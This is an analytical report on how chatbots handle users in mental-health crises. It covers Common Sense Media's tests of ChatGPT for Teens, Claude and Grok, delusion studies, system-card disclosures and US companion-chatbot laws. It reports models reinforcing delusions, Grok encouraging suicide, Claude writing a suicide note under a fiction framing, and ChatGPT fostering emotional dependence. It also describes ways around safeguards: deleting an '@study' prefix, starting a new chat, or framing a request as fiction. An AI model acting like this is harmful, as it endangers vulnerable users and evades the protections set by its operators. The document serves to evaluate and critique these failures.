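Advisers without a veto may also hear about plans earlier, because the company risks less by showing them an unfinished idea. They can be blunt in return, as was the member who warned of a "sexy suicide coach."

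OpenAI has given outsiders more control in at least one case. In October 2026, it said its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics, and let a committee of five physicists decide what to do with the 1,147-page proof. The physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians have criticised AI companies for keeping the details of such results secret. Outside control can therefore cause delays that other experts resent. Such delays are easier to justify when a company wants to launch a feature that could hurt people.

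The main criticism of advice without power is that it makes a company look more accountable than it is. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) similarly suggested that the commission on which Ross served could help shore up OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI announced the commission a week after nonprofit and labour groups had asked California's attorney general to stop the company's restructuring. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that advising AI companies was useful at all, because the companies could easily have hired mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

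Hairer accepts that companies can ignore AGMAI's advice or use it for publicity. He joined because he had already called on companies to address the problems and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one asked how. He also expected OpenAI to portray a refusal as proof that mathematicians were out of touch.

Press coverage can make advisers appear to endorse a company's work even when the company doesn't exaggerate. Engadget reported that AGMAI had "confirmed" the breakthroughs in OpenAI's October release, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. A reader of the first article could easily think that nine eminent mathematicians had checked the proofs. AGMAI can correct such a mistake publicly, but it is unclear whether the Expert Council could do the same if OpenAI launched adult mode and described it as "developed with input from experts".

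OpenAI could reduce that risk without giving the council a veto. Before launching adult mode, it could publish the members' objections alongside its own reply, so that parents and users would know what the experts had advised.

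## Independent tests of chatbots on the market

Advisers depend on what a company shows them, but anyone can open a ChatGPT account, pose as a troubled 13-year-old and record the answers. Common Sense Media did this before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It had already tested Grok and Claude that year. Other groups have tested models with invented users who have suicidal thoughts or delusions, and the newest models generally do far better in those tests than models from 2024. The evidence that ChatGPT for Teens improved on what teenagers had before is much weaker.

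### ChatGPT for Teens before and after the launch

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The group ran its first round of tests from 13 July to 17 August, the day before the launch. It ran the second from 25 August to 28 September, after confirming that its accounts had the new teen mode. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round.

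The test of crisis referrals used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis referral. Deciding beforehand was sensible, because someone who has just read a poor answer may be tempted to conclude that the prompt deserved a better one. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, then recorded what each answer contained. These are the results for the 201 prompts:

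| What the answer included | Before | After | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | ±8.7 |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | ±9.4 |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | ±9.6 |
| Any of those three | 77% | 74% | −3 | ±8.4 |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | ±5.7 |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 | ±7.3 |

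The margins in the last column are not Common Sense Media's. They come from treating the two rounds as independent samples of *n* = 201 answers each. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after, the standard error of the difference is:

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

For hotlines, the standard error of the difference is √(0.33 × 0.67/201 + 0.23 × 0.77/201), or about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 8.7 points. The ten-point fall is larger than this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point fall in answers with any resource is well within its margin, so ChatGPT may not have become worse on that measure. The rise in answers that mention a trusted adult is probably real.

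But the samples weren't independent, because the testers used the same prompts both times. Comparing the two answers to each prompt would be better. Assuming one answer per prompt, about 66 answers named a hotline before the launch and 46 did afterwards, a net loss of 20. If the answers to 20 prompts stopped naming a hotline and none started, the fall is almost certainly real. At the other extreme, all 66 could have stopped while 46 others started, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly 6–7% of the time.

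Paired data could also change the conclusion about the smaller fall, of three points. About 155 answers offered some resource before the launch and 149 afterwards. If six prompts lost their resource and none gained one, the fall would be statistically significant, since chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If 20 lost it and 14 gained it, the fall would be little evidence of a real change. The published percentages are consistent with both cases. Some prompts also belonged to the same conversation, so one early answer could influence several later ones, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

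### Which answers lost the hotline

The overall fall in hotlines combines much larger changes, some in opposite directions.

| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

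A fall from 63% to 3% looks more like a deliberate change, or a side effect of one, than random variation. It may be defensible, since a crisis line isn't always the best referral for a 13-year-old with depression, and most of the new answers told the teenager to talk to an adult. The falls for psychosis and suicide are much harder to defend. On suicide and self-harm, the share of answers with any resource stayed at 88%, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for severe harms. ChatGPT also missed that threshold for eating disorders and for psychosis and mania. Its crisis referrals were already below 95% before the launch, so teen mode did not create the problem.

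ChatGPT referred some users to crisis resources too readily. The experts thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for such a referral, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. A teenager who constantly sees these referrals may stop reading them and miss one they need.

The clinicians who reviewed the answers considered much of the content sound, and sometimes better than in July. ChatGPT refused to give a girl a minimum number of calories or help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and it recognised near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of physical danger. The answers were about half as long as before but harder to read. On matched prompts, the reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, while most 13-year-olds in the United States are in seventh or eighth grade.

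Before the launch, almost every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check such as whether the user felt faint right then. Afterwards the answers were shorter, and only 13% contained one. One prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped replying. Someone who gets that message needs to find out where the friend is.

Product features around the model also caused problems. During a long conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two versions of its answer the tester preferred. When another tester described hearing voices and then claimed it was a joke, ChatGPT agreed to delete the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult.

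These results don't prove that the launch caused the changes, because OpenAI may also have altered the underlying model between July and late September. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the new settings. Testing adult accounts in both rounds would have helped, since a model change would be the more likely cause if adults had also stopped seeing hotlines. The cause hardly matters to a parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, because the second round describes what a teenager got in September.

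Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its raters agreed, either. This matters little for the hotline figures, since two people will rarely disagree about whether an answer contains a phone number. It matters more for judgements such as "clinically sound" and for the choice of the 201 prompts, on which every percentage in the first table depends.

### Roleplay, friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, stated its limit and changed the subject. It had done the same before teen mode launched, so teen mode was not the cause. It also generally withheld self-harm methods and plans for restricting food.

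ChatGPT was less reliable at refusing violent roleplay. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't, then narrated the scene in the first person. It also missed indirect romantic prompts. It refused to respond in role to "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as the partner.

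ChatGPT's friendly language barely changed between the two rounds of testing. Testers sent 168 prompts about everyday life and relationships from accounts with listed ages of 13 and 17, and most answers were functionally the same in both rounds. When told that the user's friends thought the user talked to it too much, ChatGPT replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The rules OpenAI updated for the launch say ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT reliably sent the teenager to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

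ChatGPT's homework controls were easy to bypass. Parents can set hours during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but the setting works by adding "@study" to each message. When testers deleted that prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

### Alerts that did not arrive

To test alerts to parents, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent's account before any conversation. Testers played four teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who cut herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Testers disclosed the danger explicitly in all of them, but no alert arrived.

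The long-running accounts used for the main tests produced only four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those subjects, but neither showed when the conversation had taken place. For comparison, the group says that when its testers disclosed similar things to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

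Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI offered another explanation, saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete," according to the news outlet KSL. The company had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less, and they stood by their interpretation.

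That reply only partly answers the objection. Common Sense Media did not say how many links were older, or whether the conversations on those accounts took place after the three hours had passed. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but their links were probably also well over three hours old, so either explanation fits. OpenAI also did not switch on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so earlier conversations involving the two characters with eating disorders could not have triggered one. The testers could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

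Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a serious fault in the product. A mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her son tonight would reasonably expect the alerts to work right away. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the draft report. Its objection also doesn't explain the missing hotline numbers, because the chatbot can include a phone number in its answer whether or not a parent receives an alert.

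To test age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, summer camp and middle-school homework. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age, but no account moved to the teen version.

This shows that a child can tell ChatGPT their age and keep an adult account for at least several days, but not that age prediction never works. OpenAI's system uses patterns over time, and a week may be too short. The test also used few accounts. If there were five, a system that caught 45% of such users would still miss all five about one time in 20.

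### Who pays Common Sense Media

KSL also reported that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. It rated ChatGPT for Teens about as harshly as its scale allows, so OpenAI's funding evidently did not lead to a good rating. The funding could still affect comparisons between companies, and readers would need to know how much each company gave to judge that.

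The group also has reasons to be harsh, since it campaigns for stronger protection of children and an alarming result gets more attention than a mixed one. Its summary says that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, while the rise in answers recommending a trusted adult appears further down. But the group published that rise, along with the clinicians' praise and OpenAI's objection. It let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, which brought the three-hour delay to light, but gave the company no say over the findings.

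### The tests of Claude and Grok

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Claude "moderate" in March. Testers used Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on the website and app between January and 25 February, with free and paid accounts. They posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults.

Claude handled explicit crises well. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused to get help, Claude stayed on the subject, and a panel offered a way to call or text the 988 crisis line. Claude also tended to remember earlier signs of distress when a later question looked innocent. In tests the previous November, Common Sense Media (2025) had found that chatbots across the platforms it tested missed clear signs of this type, a problem it called "missed breadcrumbs".

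Opening a new chat often removed that protection. Testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could immediately get detailed information in the new chat about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when testers said the request was for fiction. In some answers, it warned against something dangerous and then helped with it, for example by explaining how to conceal self-harm scars. It also kept talking to users who had given strong evidence that they were under 18.

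Some of these failures look at least as serious as those in ChatGPT for Teens, which got a much worse rating. Between its 2025 reviews of ChatGPT and its latest review, Common Sense Media added tests of severe harms and longer crisis conversations, so it may not have judged Claude and ChatGPT in the same way. The two ratings therefore don't reliably show parents which chatbot is safer.

In January, Common Sense Media (2026) declared Grok, xAI's chatbot, unsafe for teenagers. Testers used Grok's app, website and public X account, in modes including Kids Mode and Conspiracy Mode. Even with Kids Mode on, Grok used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. It also built on users' delusions without prompting. The announcement gives no percentages. Researchers who tested a Grok model using a quite different method found the same weakness.

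### Simulated users in crisis

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published a much larger test, covering 77 versions and configurations of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured, and automated judges graded the conversations. Transluce checked their grades in several ways, including by comparing them with human labels.

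The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. Still, 36% is a poor result, and users would need to know which model they were using to be reassured by the 2% rate.

Most of the remaining problems arose when the user presented the danger as a task. Recent models would write fiction about suicide even when details suggested that the user was the main character, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same answer, so a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then supply the farewell note. A test that checked only for a hotline would pass such an answer.

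OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so it could compare their consumer apps with the APIs that most testers use. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the APIs. If this finding holds, the chatbots' answers depend mainly on the model's training, and API tests are a better guide to the apps than critics might expect. The older models are no longer in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through an API, and its figures for them may not match what users got at the time.

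Transluce relied on the companies for access and for anonymised findings about real use, and it has separately been assessing OpenAI's internal tests. These ties give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It published a template of its legal agreements, along with the test transcripts and the criteria its judges used, so anyone who suspects leniency can regrade the same conversations.

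In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London examined one delusion in depth. They tested how a long history of delusional conversation affects a model's next answer. In September 2025, a researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man, in a conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT app. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and ChatGPT took on a name and claimed to be conscious.

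The researchers then gave that transcript to five other models through an API, as if each had written ChatGPT's side. Every model answered 12 test prompts with no history, again with the first 50 turns and again with all 116. In one of these prompts, Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. The models answered four more prompts with the full history only, including one in which Lee described suicide as a kind of graduation. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on eight main behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score is the average for four of these behaviours, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, and the safety score is the average for the other four, including challenging the delusion and directing Lee to outside help.

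| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The gap between the bottom two rows and the rest is large and statistically significant. Gemini sometimes used the delusion itself to argue against a dangerous act. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, telling him they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Such advice works only as long as Lee trusts Gemini's account of the simulation. When Lee asked GPT-5.2 for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it instead drafted one telling them he was frightened and needed support.

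Three people separately rated 40 of the answers and largely agreed, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The sampling was weaker, because the researchers collected only one answer for each combination of model, history and prompt, except for two combinations that they repeated five times each. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok encouraged suicide in four of its five answers and hedged in the other.

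*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises this design for covering only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The first criticism is fair. The second is true of how the researcher and ChatGPT wrote the transcript, but all five models then received identical text. The third is hard to accept, since Lee's transcript includes a chatbot that claims to be conscious, and one test prompt invites the model to agree that it and Lee are the only conscious minds.

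A later test found similar differences between companies. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions at a rate of 12.3%, compared with 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its "minimal" setting and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. Newer models weren't always better. The rate was 61.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also in its minimal setting, and 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Why two sound tests can disagree

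In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns of Lee's history, so a single-message test would have made it look much safer. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 once it had the first 50 turns, because the history gave it evidence that Lee was ill. Long conversations can therefore weaken one model's safeguards and strengthen another's, and a test with short prompts may underestimate the difference between them. History stored in the account may also affect the results, as it might affect ChatGPT's parental alerts.

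Testers may also be using different versions under nearly the same name. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025) reported on 2 December that British psychologists, some of them from King's College London, had received dangerous advice from the free version of ChatGPT-5. Two weeks later, GPT-5.2 Instant had the lowest risk score in the study above. Both results could be correct, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in between. The GPT-5 version that helped write Lee's transcript had gone along with his delusion three months earlier.

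Even a single version of a chatbot can behave differently from one conversation to the next. The research assistants' notes in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describe GPT-4o losing all its safeguards within about ten turns through an API. In the ChatGPT app, it calmed one simulated user well and fed the delusions of another, so a tester who held only one of those conversations would have missed the difference.

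A chatbot's test results can depend as much on the difficulty of the prompts as on the model. The company Mpathic tested several chatbots with 300 role-played conversations about suicide, which 50 licensed clinicians designed, and ran a separate test on eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where users might describe the problem as fitness or discipline.

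In Mpathic's suicide test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful answers. Which one did better depends on whether an answer has to help or only avoid harm. Warmth matters too, because someone who feels dismissed by a chatbot may switch to a more agreeable one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a user who believed Claude Haiku 4.5 was becoming conscious. The chatbot told him it was only matching patterns and did not back down when he insisted. It confirmed no delusion and gave no harmful help, but the researchers found it more dismissive than GPT-5.5.

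The results for ChatGPT for Teens also support different verdicts depending on the measure. The product got worse at naming hotlines, got better at mentioning trusted adults, and hardly changed at offering resources of any kind. Common Sense Media faulted Claude for asking follow-up questions that prolonged sensitive conversations, then faulted ChatGPT for asking almost none. Both criticisms can be right, because asking a girl whether she has taken any pills is very different from asking what else she would like to talk about, and simply counting questions would miss that difference.

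## What companies publish, and what the law makes them publish

Independent testers can record what a chatbot answers, but they can't see who examined it before launch, how often its filters activate, or what the company learned from a failure. For those facts, the public depends on documents the companies write, and companies have mostly chosen what to include. In the United States, state laws on companion chatbots are starting to require companies to publish how they respond to suicidal users and, from 2027, how often they refer someone to a crisis service.

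### What each document covers

| Document | What it normally contains | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of a model, its known risks and its safeguards, sometimes with outsiders' findings | Around the model's launch |
| Addendum | New tests or a changed safeguard for a model that already has a card | After an update |
| Usage or misuse report | How people use the product, which policies they break and what the company does about it | At intervals |
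| Transparency page | A description of a rule, protocol or control, often in the help centre | At any time |
| Incident report | What went wrong, why, and what the company changed | After a failure |

A system card describes one version of a model, but the company can change the model or its filters the following week. The original GPT-4o card could not have covered the sycophantic update that OpenAI later released under the same name. A card published on launch day also could not have included all of GPT-4o's outside testing, because that testing was still going on.

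Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that published Saltz and Leibowicz's primer, tracks what companies disclose after launch. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure the progress of 13 companies. Among other things, they checked whether the companies share usage information, support research on social effects, and report incidents and policy violations. Companies have no standard place to publish these facts, so a parent might have to search several sites to find them for a single chatbot.

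### The addendum to GPT-5's card

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card on 27 October, so people used the new version for 24 days before they could read its test results. The addendum compares the updated model with the 15 August version in 13 categories, including psychosis and emotional reliance, the tests on which the August version did badly. Results for four of the other categories are below, given as the share of answers that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow.

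| Category | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

OpenAI created the psychosis and emotional reliance tests for this update and also ran them on the August version. The public learned how badly the August version had done only after OpenAI had replaced it. The original card could not have included the 27% score on psychosis because the test did not exist yet. But the addendum doesn't include the date OpenAI first obtained that score, and a company has an obvious reason to hold back a bad score until it can publish a good one with it.

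The improvement on those two tests is probably real but exaggerated, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model would tend to score higher on those cases even if it were no better overall.

The addendum includes some poor results. Twelve of the 13 categories improved, but results for extremism got slightly worse, and nearly 30% of answers in the harassment test still broke OpenAI's rules. The update also did worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its hallucination rate (how often it made something up) rose from 49% to 52%. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, each change has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the rise in hallucinations is probably real, but the fall in accuracy may not be. OpenAI gave no sample size for the extremism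 test, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for it.

OpenAI's announcement of the same update reported a single compliance rate for self-harm, which rose from 77% to 91%, while both self-harm rows in the addendum start above 80%. The tests probably used different conversations or standards, but neither document explains the difference. A journalist who quoted the announcement would describe the August model more harshly than one who quoted the addendum.

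### What the indexes score

Two indexes try to compare what companies disclose and how they manage risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell to 40, with IBM first and xAI and the image company Midjourney last, according to aicatnews' summary of the same name.

The 2024 average was 58, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 average of 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. The newcomers alone are unlikely to explain the fall, because if the nine returning companies had averaged 58 again, the newcomers would have needed scores of about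 zero to bring the overall average down to 40. The returning companies therefore probably scored lower, though the average doesn't show whether they disclosed less or were held to stricter criteria.

Taking part can also affect a score. In the 2024 edition, companies revealed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the seven companies that submitted their own reports for the latest edition. The researchers themselves prepared the reports for Anthropic and xAI, so a low score for either company could partly reflect its decision not to submit one. The index also scored OpenAI on o3, although GPT-5 had been out for about four months when the paper appeared.

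Wan and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of technical and governance experts to grade nine companies in six areas. Anthropic ranked first in the summer results with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute's fuller report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ranks OpenAI first in one area, risk assessment, because it runs a wider range of tests and works with outside testers.

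eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and cautions that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The tests with the deluded character Lee show how large the gap can be. OpenAI and Google have the same letter grade, but GPT-5.2 was far safer in those tests than Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The tests were about seven months older than the grades, and delusions are only one danger, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots would learn more from the answers to Lee than from the grades.

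A disclosure score measures behaviour even less directly. If it were based on whether a company publishes its mental health test results, OpenAI would get the same credit for 27% as for 92%. A company that ran the test, did well and didn't publish the results would get no credit, and neither would a company that never ran it. Disclosure still matters because it lets other people find problems, such as the 27% result in the addendum.

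### Laws on the largest developers

Some laws now require developers to write safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how they manage catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main sets of rules.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their frameworks, which must cover models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

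The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU AI Office. The public may never see this framework, whereas in California anyone can read such frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Any of the companies could have scored 54% by adopting the best commitment that any of the 12 had already made on each criterion.

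The low scores partly reflect vague wording. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise. California's fine could even encourage vagueness, since a company that promises less is less likely to be fined. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and Axios reported that reviewers for the safety index had found the same problem with four companies' commitments to pause.

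Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. A careful company whose document lacked detail would score badly. The frameworks' subject matter is a bigger limitation for most of the users in the preceding sections. A framework about catastrophic risks need not cover what the chatbot should tell the man who lost his job.

### Laws on companion chatbots

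The state laws on companion chatbots are much closer to his case. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026. All twelve require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services, but they differ in what must be made public.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT and Claude have many other uses, including emotional support, so they probably fall within the definition even though OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell them mainly as companions.

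Some other states define the term more narrowly. According to MultiState, most of the laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, and several cover only chatbots that ask unprompted personal or emotional questions. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could therefore have to publish its protocol in California but be exempt in another state.

California extended its rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill on the day the governor signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The table compares the two California laws with the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026).

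| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Operators of companion chatbots | The same operators, with most duties only for those that admit minors | Operators of AI companion chatbots |
| Company must publish | Details of its crisis protocol | A child safety policy or, if it bars minors, how it checks ages | Details of its crisis protocol and last year's number of crisis referrals |
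| Company must send to the state | Number of crisis referrals and its protocols, every year | A summary of each safety audit | No regular report |
| Starts | Yearly reports from 1 July 2027 | Publication from 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 243's duty to publish a protocol took effect before its yearly reporting requirement. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text of the newer law, notes that most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. SB 243 therefore took effect on 1 January 2026.

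Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts California, where companies report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, with Washington and Oregon, where they must put the report on their own websites. But California also makes companies publish details of their protocols, and the office must post data from the yearly reports online, so the states differ less than this contrast suggests. Washington's law has the main advantage of starting six months earlier and requiring the information to appear inside the app, where users are more likely to see it.

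Summaries of these laws can mislead readers about who is covered. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots with Private Right* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions, a phrase that seems to include ChatGPT. The law excludes only stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

MultiState reports that New York's law requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI. These requirements should help users, but neither gives outsiders any figures.

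SB 1119 requires a company that admits minors to publish a high-level description of how it identifies them and what it does next. OpenAI already explains much of this on its help pages. The law doesn't require OpenAI to publish the error rates of its age prediction, which Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said were missing. Anthropic bars minors, so if the law covers Claude, the company will have to publish how it checks ages.

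SB 1119 also requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. An update like OpenAI's in October 2025 would probably count as a substantial change. The assessment must summarise the company's own tests for harm to children and describe any outside experts who helped develop new ones. A good system card contains much of the same information, but the company must only document the assessment and does not have to publish it. The public will see the child safety policy and, later, a high-level summary of an independent audit.

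SB 1119 requires the company to set up a public channel where anyone can report a child's dangerous conversation directly to it. The company doesn't have to publish these reports or say how many it receives.

### What a count of referrals would show

The number of crisis referrals will be one of the few figures that several companies have to disclose, but it will be easy to misread. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion weekly users, cutting the filter's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers weekly flags from about 11.3 million to 2.3 million while finding just as many people at risk. If each flag produces one referral, the company with the better filter will report about 80% fewer referrals.

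A fall in crisis referrals could equally mean that the filter had started to miss people at risk. To tell which explanation is right, readers would need to know how many people used the chatbot and how many at-risk users it failed to flag. Neither California nor Washington requires those figures. A chatbot that sends crisis hotline numbers to teenagers asking about ADHD would look especially attentive to risk, because those unnecessary referrals would raise its count.

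Companies may also count referrals differently. After Anthropic's banner appears, it does not return for about two hours, so one long conversation might produce one referral on Claude and several on a chatbot without that limit. The laws don't make clear whether a hotline in the text of an answer counts the same as a banner.

SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, which should make their figures easier to compare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* doubts that any single method can do this, because researchers don't agree on which signals best predict risk. Some established methods also depend on people reporting their own state of mind, which not everyone does. Companies therefore have to choose a method and hope that regulators accept it, and two companies could comply in good faith but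 publish counts that aren't comparable.

### Anthropic's crisis protocol

Anthropic has published a short protocol on how Claude responds to suicide and self-harm. It covers the detection system and helpline banner described earlier. It also discloses that the banner may appear when a user asks how to help someone else in distress, so both a novelist and a worried friend could see it.

The document has no date and cites no law, but its wording makes SB 243 a likely reason Anthropic wrote it. The law requires a protocol for "preventing the production of" content about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic describes its approach as a way "to prevent the production of" such content. The document also has a section headed "Evidence-based Methods". It ends with a warning that the service may be unsuitable for some people, including minors, which closely resembles a warning the law requires. Anthropic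 may have avoided naming the law because doing so could suggest that it considers Claude a companion chatbot.

Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, was more explicit. Its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) cites California's companion chatbot law as its basis and is dated 22 December 2025, ten days before the date usually given for the law taking effect. Inflection also directs users to local services through ThroughLine.

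Anthropic's protocol and OpenAI's addendum both concern vulnerable users, but they contain very different information.

| | OpenAI's addendum | Anthropic's protocol |
|---|---|---|
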